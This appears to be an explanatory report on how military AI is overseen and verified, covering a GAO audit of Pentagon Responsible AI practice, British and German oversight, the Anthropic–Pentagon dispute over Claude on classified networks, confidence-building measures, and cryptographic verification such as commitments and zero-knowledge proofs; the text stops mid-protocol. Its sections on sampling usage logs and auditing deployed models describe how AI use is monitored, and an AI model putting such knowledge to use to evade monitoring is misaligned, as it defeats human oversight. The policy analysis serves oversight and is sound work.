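GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, shows that an auditor with access to the Pentagon can learn a lot, though little of it may concern the AI systems themselves. The audit was requested in a Senate report on the defence bill for fiscal 2025, and GAO worked on it from September 2024 until publication.

The audit compared practice with the Pentagon's own policy. In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary set out six tenets of "Responsible AI", which cover governance, soldiers' trust, the product lifecycle, requirements, cooperation and the workforce. A 2022 implementation plan added 64 lines of effort. The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR, in a report that KJZZ carried, that they are in "a memo", which is weaker than a department instruction.

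GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025.

| Subject | Answers from the 10 organisations |
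|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities, in guidance | Seven had taken steps to establish them |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four projects had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

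The answers suggest that the Pentagon finds it easier to create committees than to write requirements. A programme with no monitoring requirement, for example, can pass all its tests even if nobody has planned to monitor it. The last row is easy to misread, because the six organisations that had identified risks had at least looked for them, while the other four may have safe projects or may not have looked hard enough.

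In 2023 the Pentagon authorised 10 posts in its central Responsible AI Division, one of them for an ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The working council through which the armed services share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. According to Military Times, officials from four organisations said that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter defining responsibilities or how often it should meet.

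In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its AI office from the deputy secretary to the head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* cites analysts who feared the move would reduce attention to AI and create new bureaucratic barriers. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while restructuring the office.

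### The Pentagon's answer and the survey's limits

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ, and the Pentagon did not say when it would. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out two earlier recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, these would settle which organisations handle particular duties in AI collaboration, and would assign responsibility and set a deadline for identifying the AI workforce.

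Hegseth defended the Pentagon's priorities in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His strategy that month kept the term "Responsible AI", but GAO notes that it tied the term to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An auditor who tests a programme against responsible AI in 2027 may therefore apply a different standard from the one in the 2021 memo.

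Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and GAO says its results cannot be generalised. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the real total was probably higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of projects. Even if GAO had chosen the 10 at random, three "don't know" answers would have been compatible with anywhere between about 7% and 65% of all projects giving that answer.

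The answers also came from the organisations running the projects. Some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not yet know how monitoring will work. The survey closed five months before the January strategy, so it cannot show what the push for speed has changed.

GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework, summarised in Homeland Security Today's *GAO Develops Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Federal Agencies*, covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, but the 2026 audit dealt mostly with governance and gives no error rates for the 10 projects. The staffing figures are more reliable than the survey because they describe the whole division, though they also come from Pentagon officials. A government can also publish such figures without helping an enemy.

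### What Congress has asked for

Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a team under its AI office to assess AI models, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework, including standards for performance, testing and security, and until January 2028 to apply it to the major systems. An earlier act requires annual reports to the defence committees through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed.

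These duties could give lawmakers a common assessment of many systems, which the GAO survey lacked. But the office in charge left most of its responsible AI posts empty, and it will be assessing its own department's models. The assessment goes to Congress in classified form, so outsiders will learn little from it. Even the committees may struggle to judge it, because few of their staff have both a clearance and experience testing machine learning.

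The number of reports that the Pentagon must write for Congress rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 in 2020, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The department has started using AI to draft some of them, and it is unclear how officials check these drafts for accuracy. Adding more reporting requirements may not improve oversight if nobody has time to write the reports carefully or to read them.

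The successor act, for fiscal 2027, was still under discussion in autumn 2026, and it is unclear which AI duties the final text will contain. In a letter of 21 September, the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies may have put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for the act to include protections for safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

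### Annual assurance in Britain

Britain relies more on the ministry to check itself. JSP 936 requires a statement each year from every major defence organisation, which gives a senior official an opportunity to ask why an assessment is late.

Several steps separate the evidence from anyone outside the ministry. Suppose a test team finds that operators approve almost every alert, including the false ones. The project may record this as a moderate risk, the organisation running the project may report that it manages all moderate risks properly, and a minister may then assure Parliament that the ministry has effective controls. Each statement could be accurate, but Parliament would not learn that operators were approving false alerts.

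The UK Ministry of Defence does publish some material. *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the work of the officers responsible for AI in each organisation. It also describes the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of experts that has offered advice, scrutiny and challenge since 2021. The panel's remit covers principles, policies and frameworks, which are more general than the test results of a particular drone.

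The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament and has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs, could go further by comparing a sample of annual statements with the evidence behind them. It may examine whether the ministry spends money well but may not question the aims of government policy. It could therefore report that a targeting aid had never met its error limit, but not that Britain should do without one. No British body has the American test office's legal role in delaying production. The Defence Safety Authority can halt an activity that endangers people, but it sits inside the ministry, and a safe system may still perform poorly at tasks such as finding tanks.

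Britain's Parliament has reason to be wary of assurances given without evidence. During the 1970s, successive governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, and did not tell Parliament about it until January 1980. Legislators had voted for the defence budget every year without knowing that some of the money went to Chevaline.

### The contrast with Germany

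In Germany, the finance ministry must submit any defence contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before the defence ministry signs it. Committee members can reject the contract or attach conditions, such as a test that the supplier must pass before a larger order. In Britain, the House of Commons approves defence spending in much larger blocks.

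The Bundestag's defence committee can also become a committee of inquiry, which can call witnesses and obtain files. It did so in 2013, after the defence ministry abandoned the Euro Hawk, a large surveillance drone, at a cost of more than €500 million. The project failed partly because German airworthiness officials lacked technical documents from the American manufacturer. Germany's federal auditors also reportedly received some files late and with passages blacked out, because the ministry had promised the manufacturer confidentiality.

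Early approval gives legislators more influence than an audit after the money is spent, but it did not prevent the Euro Hawk failure. The committee judges a contract before anyone has tested the finished system. Its €25 million threshold is also high for software, so a small AI upgrade to a drone already in service could fall below it.

### What Anthropic could see

The supplier of a classified system may lose sight of it, as public bodies do. This became clear in 2026 in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude ran on the department's classified networks.

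Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI made possible. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, that the law and its own policies already set limits, and that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. When they failed to agree, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

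Bot Mutiny reports that on 13 October 2026 the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, and that the Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation.

Part of the legal argument was about the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, after delivering the model. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch, could not read what military users typed, and could not change the model on a classified network without the government's approval. If this is right, the company could hardly have interrupted an operation. But it also could not have checked whether the Pentagon respected the limits Anthropic wanted, and it would have had to trust the Pentagon to follow any limits in the contract.

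A supplier can scan requests on its own servers for misuse, notice that a model keeps inventing map coordinates, and correct the fault. On a classified network, someone in the unit using the model has to notice the problem, describe it without including secrets, and get permission to send the description out. Cleared engineers who work alongside the unit can help, but they may not be free to tell their colleagues what they saw.

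The Pentagon, by contrast, can read its own logs, but it cannot examine the training data or all the tests behind the model unless the supplier has agreed to show them. Each side therefore holds part of the evidence an investigator would need after a bad recommendation.

War on the Rocks sees several problems with leaving such policy decisions to private companies, but it also argues that the Pentagon weakens its claim to be the only judge of proper use when it cannot independently assess the models it buys. The June 2026 order to end contracts with companies that impose limits also gives suppliers a reason not to ask how the Pentagon uses their models.

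### A neutral auditor

A neutral auditor could review the military's logs alongside the supplier's test records. The supplier and the Pentagon would agree on a small team whose members held the necessary clearances and had signed the supplier's confidentiality terms. The team would give each side only agreed findings, such as the number of sessions that fell outside the permitted uses and a description, without operational details, of any serious fault.

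Random sampling would detect frequent misuse more reliably than rare misuse. If the team read 300 randomly chosen sessions and found no forbidden use, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all sessions involved forbidden use. On a network with 10,000 sessions a day, there could still be nearly 100 of these a day. The uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon might be rare and grave, so the team would also need to examine every session connected to an attack. It could do this only if the logs recorded that connection and nobody had moved the sensitive work to a network outside the agreement.

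The Pentagon could object that such an auditor would restore the company's veto, since the company might withdraw after a report of forbidden use. The agreement could partly answer this objection by sending such reports first to the inspector general or the defence committees, which are already authorised to see classified information. The company could object that an auditor whose clearance depends on the Pentagon is not neutral. Giving the auditor a fixed term and requiring the Pentagon to explain any withdrawn clearance to Congress would help, though the auditor would still depend on the Pentagon for clearance.

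Staffing an audit team with qualified people would be harder than giving it legal powers. *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026) reports that federal officials told GAO they have limited access to data scientists who can evaluate suppliers' proposals and AI performance. Security clearances can also take most of a year. The June 2026 memorandum calls for a reserve corps of outside technical experts, which could supply the team, but War on the Rocks warns that the plan will remain an aspiration until Congress funds it.

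## What states can disclose to one another

Unlike a domestic auditor, who has a legal right to at least part of the file on a classified system, a foreign government learns only what the owner decides to tell it. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that states take to reduce mistrust and miscalculation between them. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, traces the term to 1975, when 35 states agreed at Helsinki to notify one another of major military activities and to exchange observers.

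A state has to choose what to disclose, to whom and when. The model in the earlier example finds 95% of tanks by day but only 55% at dusk. An ally needs the dusk figure before using the model in a joint operation. A rival could use the same figure to plan an attack, but it might be reassured to learn that national rules forbid using any recognition model in conditions it has not been tested in. Once the force has withdrawn the model and its successors no longer share the weakness, the state could publish the whole test report at little risk.

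### A ladder of disclosures

The options below are ordered roughly from least to most revealing. States need not adopt them in that order. For example, two rivals might notify each other of incidents without ever having published how they test their systems.

| Disclosure | What it reveals | What stays protected | What a recipient can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish policy | Who must approve a system, and on what grounds | Every system and every result | The state has rules that others can hold it to, though its staff may not follow them |
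| Publish methods for testing and legal review | The steps, the experts involved and the kinds of evidence | Test data, error limits and findings on any weapon | Which checks the state knows how to make, and which its method omits |
| Exchange summaries | Numbers of reviews, retests and rejections; broad test conditions | Weak points and exact scores | Whether practice matches the published method, if the numbers are true |
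| Notify incidents | That a system failed, where and when | Logs and the technical cause | Whether an event was probably an accident |
| Let others observe demonstrations | Behaviour in the conditions shown | Software, data and behaviour elsewhere | The system can do this at least once |
| Share records with allies | Results for each condition and known failures | The model's parameters and the most sensitive data | Whether to rely on the system in a joint operation |

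Readers can learn from what a state's published methods omit. If a state's guide to legal reviews has no step for software updates, readers can infer that the state may field altered weapons without a new review. Puscas suggests that states describe the process and name the departments involved while withholding anything sensitive.

Summaries of weapons reviews reveal more about some states than others. Suppose a large power announces that it reviewed 14 AI-enabled weapons last year, attached conditions to nine and rejected one. The figures don't reveal which weapon it rejected. A small state with only one such weapon would reveal the result of that weapon's review if it published the same figures.

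Timing matters most when states disclose incidents. If a drone with faulty navigation crosses a border at night, its owner can phone the neighbouring state within minutes, give the drone's position and explain how it is trying to recall the drone. The neighbour can compare this with its own radar, whereas a full report a year later would come too late to prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link for crises in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A caller can lie and describe a deliberate probe as a malfunction, and the neighbour might believe this once, but it probably wouldn't if the caller gave the same excuse five times in a month.

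When a state demonstrates a drone to others, it usually picks the place, the weather and the software version. Observers would learn more if they could choose the conditions on the day from an agreed list. They would still not know whether the state had installed the same version on its other drones, which is a problem for technical methods of external verification.

### What the political documents ask for

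The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 covers all military AI, including payroll software. Endorsing states should subject these systems to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within their defined uses and across their entire life cycles. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Steene, who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks confirm in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the auditing clause discussed earlier was not meant to give outsiders access.

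Endorsers promise to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation", but each decides what is appropriate, so a government could keep this promise by publishing a two-page policy. The endorsers also agreed to continue their discussions. At their first meeting, in March 2024, the 54 endorsers planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

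The REAIM summits produced a separate series of documents, none of them legally binding. The Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, commits states to further discussion of test protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring, but not to carrying them out. It also encourages legal reviews, confidence-building measures and exchanges of good practices and lessons learned.

The 2026 successor, Pathways to Action, is more specific. Domestically, it invites states to link each system to the uses for which they have tested and validated it, and to maintain audit trails, documentation and mechanisms for reporting incidents across the life cycle (REAIM, 2026). Between states, it proposes voluntary sharing of policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, "where consistent with national security". It also recommends that states explore visits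 to facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These proposals cover the first two rungs of the ladder and touch on incidents and visits, but they do not ask states to disclose audit trails or test results.

Support for the REAIM documents has fallen. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says that more than 50 states endorsed the first document in 2023, including the United States and China. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that 61 states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States but not China, which sent a delegation. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By July, the *A Coruña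 Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 45 states.

The more demanding text may have put some states off. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) also reports delegates saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The group of endorsers is poorly suited to reducing mistrust. Most of the 45 are European, and Russia, Israel and India are missing along with the United States and China. Even if every endorser shared its methods faithfully, the information would mostly reach states that are unlikely to fight one another.

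### The United Nations and the Geneva compromise

Two UN General Assembly resolutions give states occasions to describe their practice with military AI if they wish, but neither obliges them to disclose how they test it. In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at all stages of its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Russia was one of the few states to vote against it. In resolution 80/58, a year later, the Assembly called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026.

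The Netherlands and South Korea led REAIM and also sponsored both resolutions, so RSIS rejects the idea that this UN work drew states away from REAIM. But other states may still prefer one forum to the other. In 2025, UNIDIR helped run five regional consultations, centred on Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that many states at these consultations preferred UN processes to initiatives outside the organisation.

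The United States has moved in the other direction. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered to the Assembly's disarmament committee, calls efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". It also claims that the United States sets "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", but offers no evidence that another state could examine.

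Talks on autonomous weapons take place under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

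The conference agreed to give the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in the General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before. Even if the experts finish on time, their instrument will deal with autonomous weapons, so it might not cover a decision aid that ranks targets for a person to approve, or the aid's test records.

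### What the Vienna Document can and cannot teach

The Vienna Document is the most developed system of military disclosure in Europe. It is a politically binding agreement that members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted in 1990. Each year, members exchange data on their forces and major equipment. Under the 2011 version, a state gives at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that reaches 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, and invites observers if it reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Members may also inspect one another's territory a limited number of times a year, ask for an explanation of unusual military activity, and attend demonstrations of new types of major equipment.

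Much of this works because tanks are large and hard to hide, so inspectors can count them and check the count against satellite images. States can still exploit the rules. In 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just under the threshold for inviting observers, but several NATO governments believed the real number was far higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the procedure to ask Russia about the forces massing on its border and got no reply. The agreement could not prevent the invasion, but other governments could see that Russia had declined to explain the buildup.

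Several features of software make the same approach difficult:

- A force can copy a model onto a thousand drones overnight, so a count of models indicates little about military strength.
- Two drones may look and fly alike although one needs a person's approval to attack and the other does not. The difference may be a single setting.
- A tank brigade that inspectors visit in May will be much the same in June, but engineers could replace a model on the evening after the visit.
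- There is no obvious threshold for notification. A small update can change which vehicles a model marks as tanks, and a large one may only improve the menus.

Puscas cites a UN expert group on outer space that distinguished measures about capabilities from measures about behaviour. For systems that depend on software, disclosures about behaviour work better than disclosures about capabilities. A state could announce an exercise with a hundred autonomous drones near a border, name an officer to contact about unusual flights, and answer questions within a fixed time. Its neighbours could check much of this with radar and their own cameras, without inspecting the software, but they would learn little about how well the drones distinguish tanks from lorries.

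### Who wants voluntary exchange, and who does not

Russia, Türkiye and Britain have supported confidence-building measures in the talks on autonomous weapons. Türkiye wanted to prioritize them as part of a step-by-step approach. Britain argued in 2023 that a binding treaty could not adequately provide such measures, but added that adopting the measures would not rule out a treaty and that they would still be needed to implement one.

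States that want binding rules worry that voluntary measures will replace them. Pakistan has argued that such measures get their meaning from legal rules and can complement but not substitute for them. The Non-Aligned Movement and a group of mostly Latin American, African and Asian states took a similar position. A state can hold this view and still support voluntary measures, as Pakistan did when it endorsed the 2026 REAIM document.

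A third group of concerns is about intrusion and unequal burdens. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, several participants wanted to close the gap between states that lead in AI and those that do not, and Puscas notes that small delegations may lack the staff for another process. Afina similarly found in 2025 that uneven access to expertise, data and infrastructure affected which risks states saw and which forms of governance they thought possible. A small state that imports a system may have to report on it even though the foreign supplier forbids disclosure of the tests, and it may have nobody who can interpret the reports it receives in return. Participants in the consultations wanted neutral, independent channels for dealing with other states and with industry.

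The 2024 workshop also scored possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and expected impact.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practices in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on limits for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
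| Publish methods for legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Participants preferred training other countries' legal reviewers (3.3 for acceptability) to publishing their own methods. Puscas thinks this may mean states are less willing to share information about their own processes. The scores come from one meeting of selected states, and she warns that a larger group might have answered differently, so small differences between scores mean little. The contrast between strategies and limits is more suggestive. Participants found strategies, which each government writes for itself, easiest to accept, but they expected more from an agreement that would limit what they do.

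### Is voluntary disclosure too cheap to believe?

A government chooses what it discloses, so it can publish its best test result and withhold the rest. It may also promise only what it can do without giving anything up. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the US Council on Foreign Relations, describes the REAIM documents as unenforceable and typically made up of common-sense commitments.

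A disclosure is informative to the extent that a careless state would find it harder to make than a careful one would. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a neighbour thinks a state is equally likely to be careful or careless with military AI, and that 90% of careful states and 80% of careless ones publish a policy on responsible use. Seeing the policy should raise the neighbour's estimate that the state is careful from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose that 60% of careful states, but only 10% of careless ones, would let foreign observers choose the conditions of a demonstration. Such an invitation should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

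A common argument is that even modest disclosures become informative if states make them specific, repeat them and use the same form. Suppose a state declares that it retests every new version of a targeting model, and three years later reports 12 new versions and seven retests. Other governments can ask about the five missing retests, whereas a promise of "rigorous testing" alone would have given them no specific gap to ask about.

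Suppose too that a careless state has a 20% chance of contradicting itself in each annual report if its reports are specific, and a 1% chance if they are vague. If the chances are independent from year to year, the probability of at least one contradiction over five years is 67% with specific reports and 5% with vague ones.

Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests two limits to this reply. Its members are supposed to submit annual forms on matters such as laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent, partly because states lack trained staff but more because many are unwilling to take part. Some errors also come from haste or poor coordination between agencies. If even a careful state has a 5% chance of making such an error each year, it has about a 23% chance of contradicting itself within five years. A contradiction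 is therefore a good reason to question a state but weak grounds for accusing it, and the procedure should let states correct their forms.

The other limit is harder to overcome, because a state can invent figures that agree with one another. Other states cannot tell whether consistent reports are true unless they have independent evidence to compare them with. The reply therefore works best for disclosures about things other states can observe, such as exercises, incidents and exports, and worst for error rates on a secret test.

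Repeated disclosure also needs somebody to design the form, collect the answers and notice what has changed. RSIS points out that Pathways to Action omits a permanent dialogue mechanism, which GC REAIM had recommended. A new expert group was the least popular idea in the UNIDIR survey. An existing forum may not be able to do this work either. Procedural disputes at the November conference prevented members from reviewing how states were implementing the existing conventional-weapons treaty. The 45 endorsers of the 2026 document could start with a one-page form that covers how many systems they reviewed, updated, retested and suspended in the past year, and publish the answers, including any blanks.

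## Verifying claims about a classified system

Other governments can check a state's reports on its military AI only against evidence that the state did not produce, and they usually have to get that evidence without seeing the system.

What the inspector can establish depends on the claim. A state might make four statements about drones that carry the armoured-vehicle model from earlier examples:

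- Process: we test every version before we field it.
- Test: version 7 passed the agreed test for false alarms.
- Deployment: version 7 is the model on all our drones.
- Use: the drones attack only targets that an officer has approved.

Each claim is harder to check than the one above it. An inspector can check the process claim by reading and comparing documents in a few offices, without touching the model, though documents are also the easiest evidence to forge. To check the test claim, someone has to run the secret model on images its developers have never seen. The deployment claim covers thousands of copies at many bases, and engineers could replace any of them at any time. The use claim concerns what people and machines do in combat, when no inspector is present. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. For example, a flawless test of version 7 is weak evidence about drones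 that run version 8.

### Why missiles were easier to count

Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia told each other where their long-range missiles were and gave each one a unique number. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover. For nine years, this let inspectors confirm how many warheads a missile carried without learning how the warheads worked. The inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

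Satellites monitored the missiles between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, borrows a clause from the treaty that limited anti-missile systems, under which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and remote sensors. This kind of monitoring works well for only some technologies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI-enabled drone is more like the fermenter.

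Verification is difficult partly because autonomy may depend on a single setting that nobody can see from outside. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for a group of scientists who want to ban autonomous weapons, but they accepted that proving the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible". Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. An inspector who finds an autonomous mode therefore may not have found a violation.

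Software can also change after an inspection. In *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) concludes that an inspection gives certainty only for a very short time. He suggests looking for specialised AI chips, which are harder to swap than code, but concedes that a small drone may run its model on an ordinary processor.

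Inspection may also expose weaknesses. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed to reassure one side may show it how to defeat the other. Daley warns that even routine reports would show inspectors how fast a state's engineers work if they covered every new version of its model.

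Finally, a test of a model covers only the conditions the testers chose, so it can't be complete in the way a count of the warheads on a missile is.

### A test that hides the warhead

Nuclear scientists have worked on a related problem: how to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that compares the object with a reference warhead. A neutron beam passes through each one into a set of detectors. The pattern of neutrons would reveal the design, so the hosts secretly preload the detectors with the opposite pattern. If the object matches the reference, the two patterns add up to the same number everywhere and the inspector sees a blank image.

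To stop the host from loading a false pattern, the inspector decides at random which detectors go behind the reference and which go behind the object under test. A dishonest host has an even chance of being caught in each round, so its chance of going undetected for ten rounds is about one in a thousand. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the principle with metal cubes in place of warheads.

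The method shows that two objects match, but inspectors need another reason to believe that the reference object is a real warhead. Comparing software files raises the same difficulty, because a file that matches the tested one may not be the one installed on the deployed system.

### Fingerprints and sealed promises

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code that serves as its fingerprint. Mittelsteadt's example is the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become 64 characters. Changing one letter changes the whole code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. With the best current functions, nobody has found a practical way to create two different files with the same code. Older functions have proved vulnerable, so any agreement would need a procedure for replacing the function it uses.

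A state can use a fingerprint to prove later that a document has not changed, a method cryptographers call a commitment. It gives the inspector the fingerprint now and the document later, and the inspector recalculates the fingerprint to check that the two match. If the document is short or predictable, the state adds a secret random number before computing the fingerprint so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses against the fingerprint.

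This helps with the process claim. If a ministry deposits the fingerprint of its test plan with a neutral institute before a test, it can produce the plan at a later accident inquiry and show that it did not lower the pass mark after seeing the results. The fingerprint shows what the ministry wrote and when, but not whether the document is true, so investigators still have to find out whether anyone followed the plan.

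A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a change is trivial or dangerous. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu and teaching the model to recognise a new target both produce a completely different fingerprint. States that exchanged fingerprints would need a procedure for explaining updates, or every routine repair would look like a violation. Mittelsteadt considered giving inspectors scrambled code that still runs, which would let them compare versions directly, but in 2021 even the best scrambling could be undone in about a day.

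### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector verify that a calculation is correct without learning its secret inputs. Suppose a recognition model *f* has secret parameters *θ*. The inspector knows the commitment *C*, an image *x* and the model's answer *y*. The state proves that it holds parameters *θ* that match *C* and for which *f*(*x*, *θ*) = *y*.

Many of these proofs turn each layer of the model into a claim about a very long sum. Suppose the state claims that a polynomial *h* with 30 variables adds up to *H* over every combination of zeros and ones. That is more than a billion terms, but the checker does not have to add them:

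1. The state sends a polynomial *q*(*z*), which is the same sum with the first variable left free.
2. The checker confirms that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = *H*, then picks a random number *r*.
3. The state must now justify the value *q*(*r*) in the same way, using the next variable.
4. After 30 rounds, the checker has only one value of *h* left to confirm.

A false claim passes a round only if the checker's random number is one of the few points where the false polynomial equals the true one. The checker chooses from more than 10^76 numbers, so this is extremely unlikely.

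Producing a proof takes far longer than checking it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) shortens the work by dividing a proof into parts that a computer can build simultaneously. A machine with 192 processor cores took 20.6 seconds to prove one answer from VGG16, a well-known image classifier, compared with 67 seconds for an earlier system. Checking the proof took about a millisecond. At those speeds, a test on 1,300 images would take over seven hours to prove and about a second to check. A model that searches large drone images would probably need longer. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports 2.2 seconds per image for another system, zkPyTorch, so proving times vary widely between methods.

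An inspector could not use these systems unchanged. They assume that the model's design is public and only its parameters are secret, which an armed force might not accept. The checker also usually sees the model's output for every test image, so an inspector would learn which images the model gets wrong. A version for arms control would have to count the errors inside the proof and reveal only whether the total was below the limit. The state would also see the test images and could use them to train its next model.

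Language models take much longer to check. Sanjaya and colleagues needed 30.6 seconds to prove a calculation that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, made on 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The calculation itself took less than a tenth of a second on the same machine. *Toward Web 4.0* reports 150 seconds per token for zkPyTorch with a larger model, Llama-3 8B. At that rate, proving a 500-token operational plan would take about 21 hours.

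A faster way to verify a model's calculations may disclose more about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its own protocol with an older one, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a language model with seven billion parameters. The new protocol commits to the whole calculation in about six milliseconds, then opens selected parts for checking, including some of the model's parameters. A commercial supplier might tolerate this, but a state that allowed many checks of a weapon would gradually disclose part of the weapon's model.

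For conventional code, *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) shows how to prove that a system obeys a formal rule without disclosing the system's description. A government might prove that a drone's control program can never move from "search" to "fire" without passing through "approved". The computation required grows with the square of the number of states the program can be in. The rule also has to be exact, so the method could check a firing sequence but not whether a drone recognises ambulances. Someone would still have to show that the drone runs the program described.

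### A sealed test, step by step

Another way to protect both sides is to run the test in a place that neither can look into. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts its memory and keeps out even the owner of the computer. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software running there, a process called attestation.

Suppose an inspector wants to check that version 7 of the armoured-vehicle model rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks. A protocol could have six steps:

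1. Both sides agree on the conditions, the definition of an error and the pass mark. The test will use images of 1,000 separate civilian vehicles and 300 tanks over farmland in daylight. The model passes if it marks no more than 12 of the civilian vehicles and at least 270 of the tanks.
2. The state gives the inspector a commitment to version 7.
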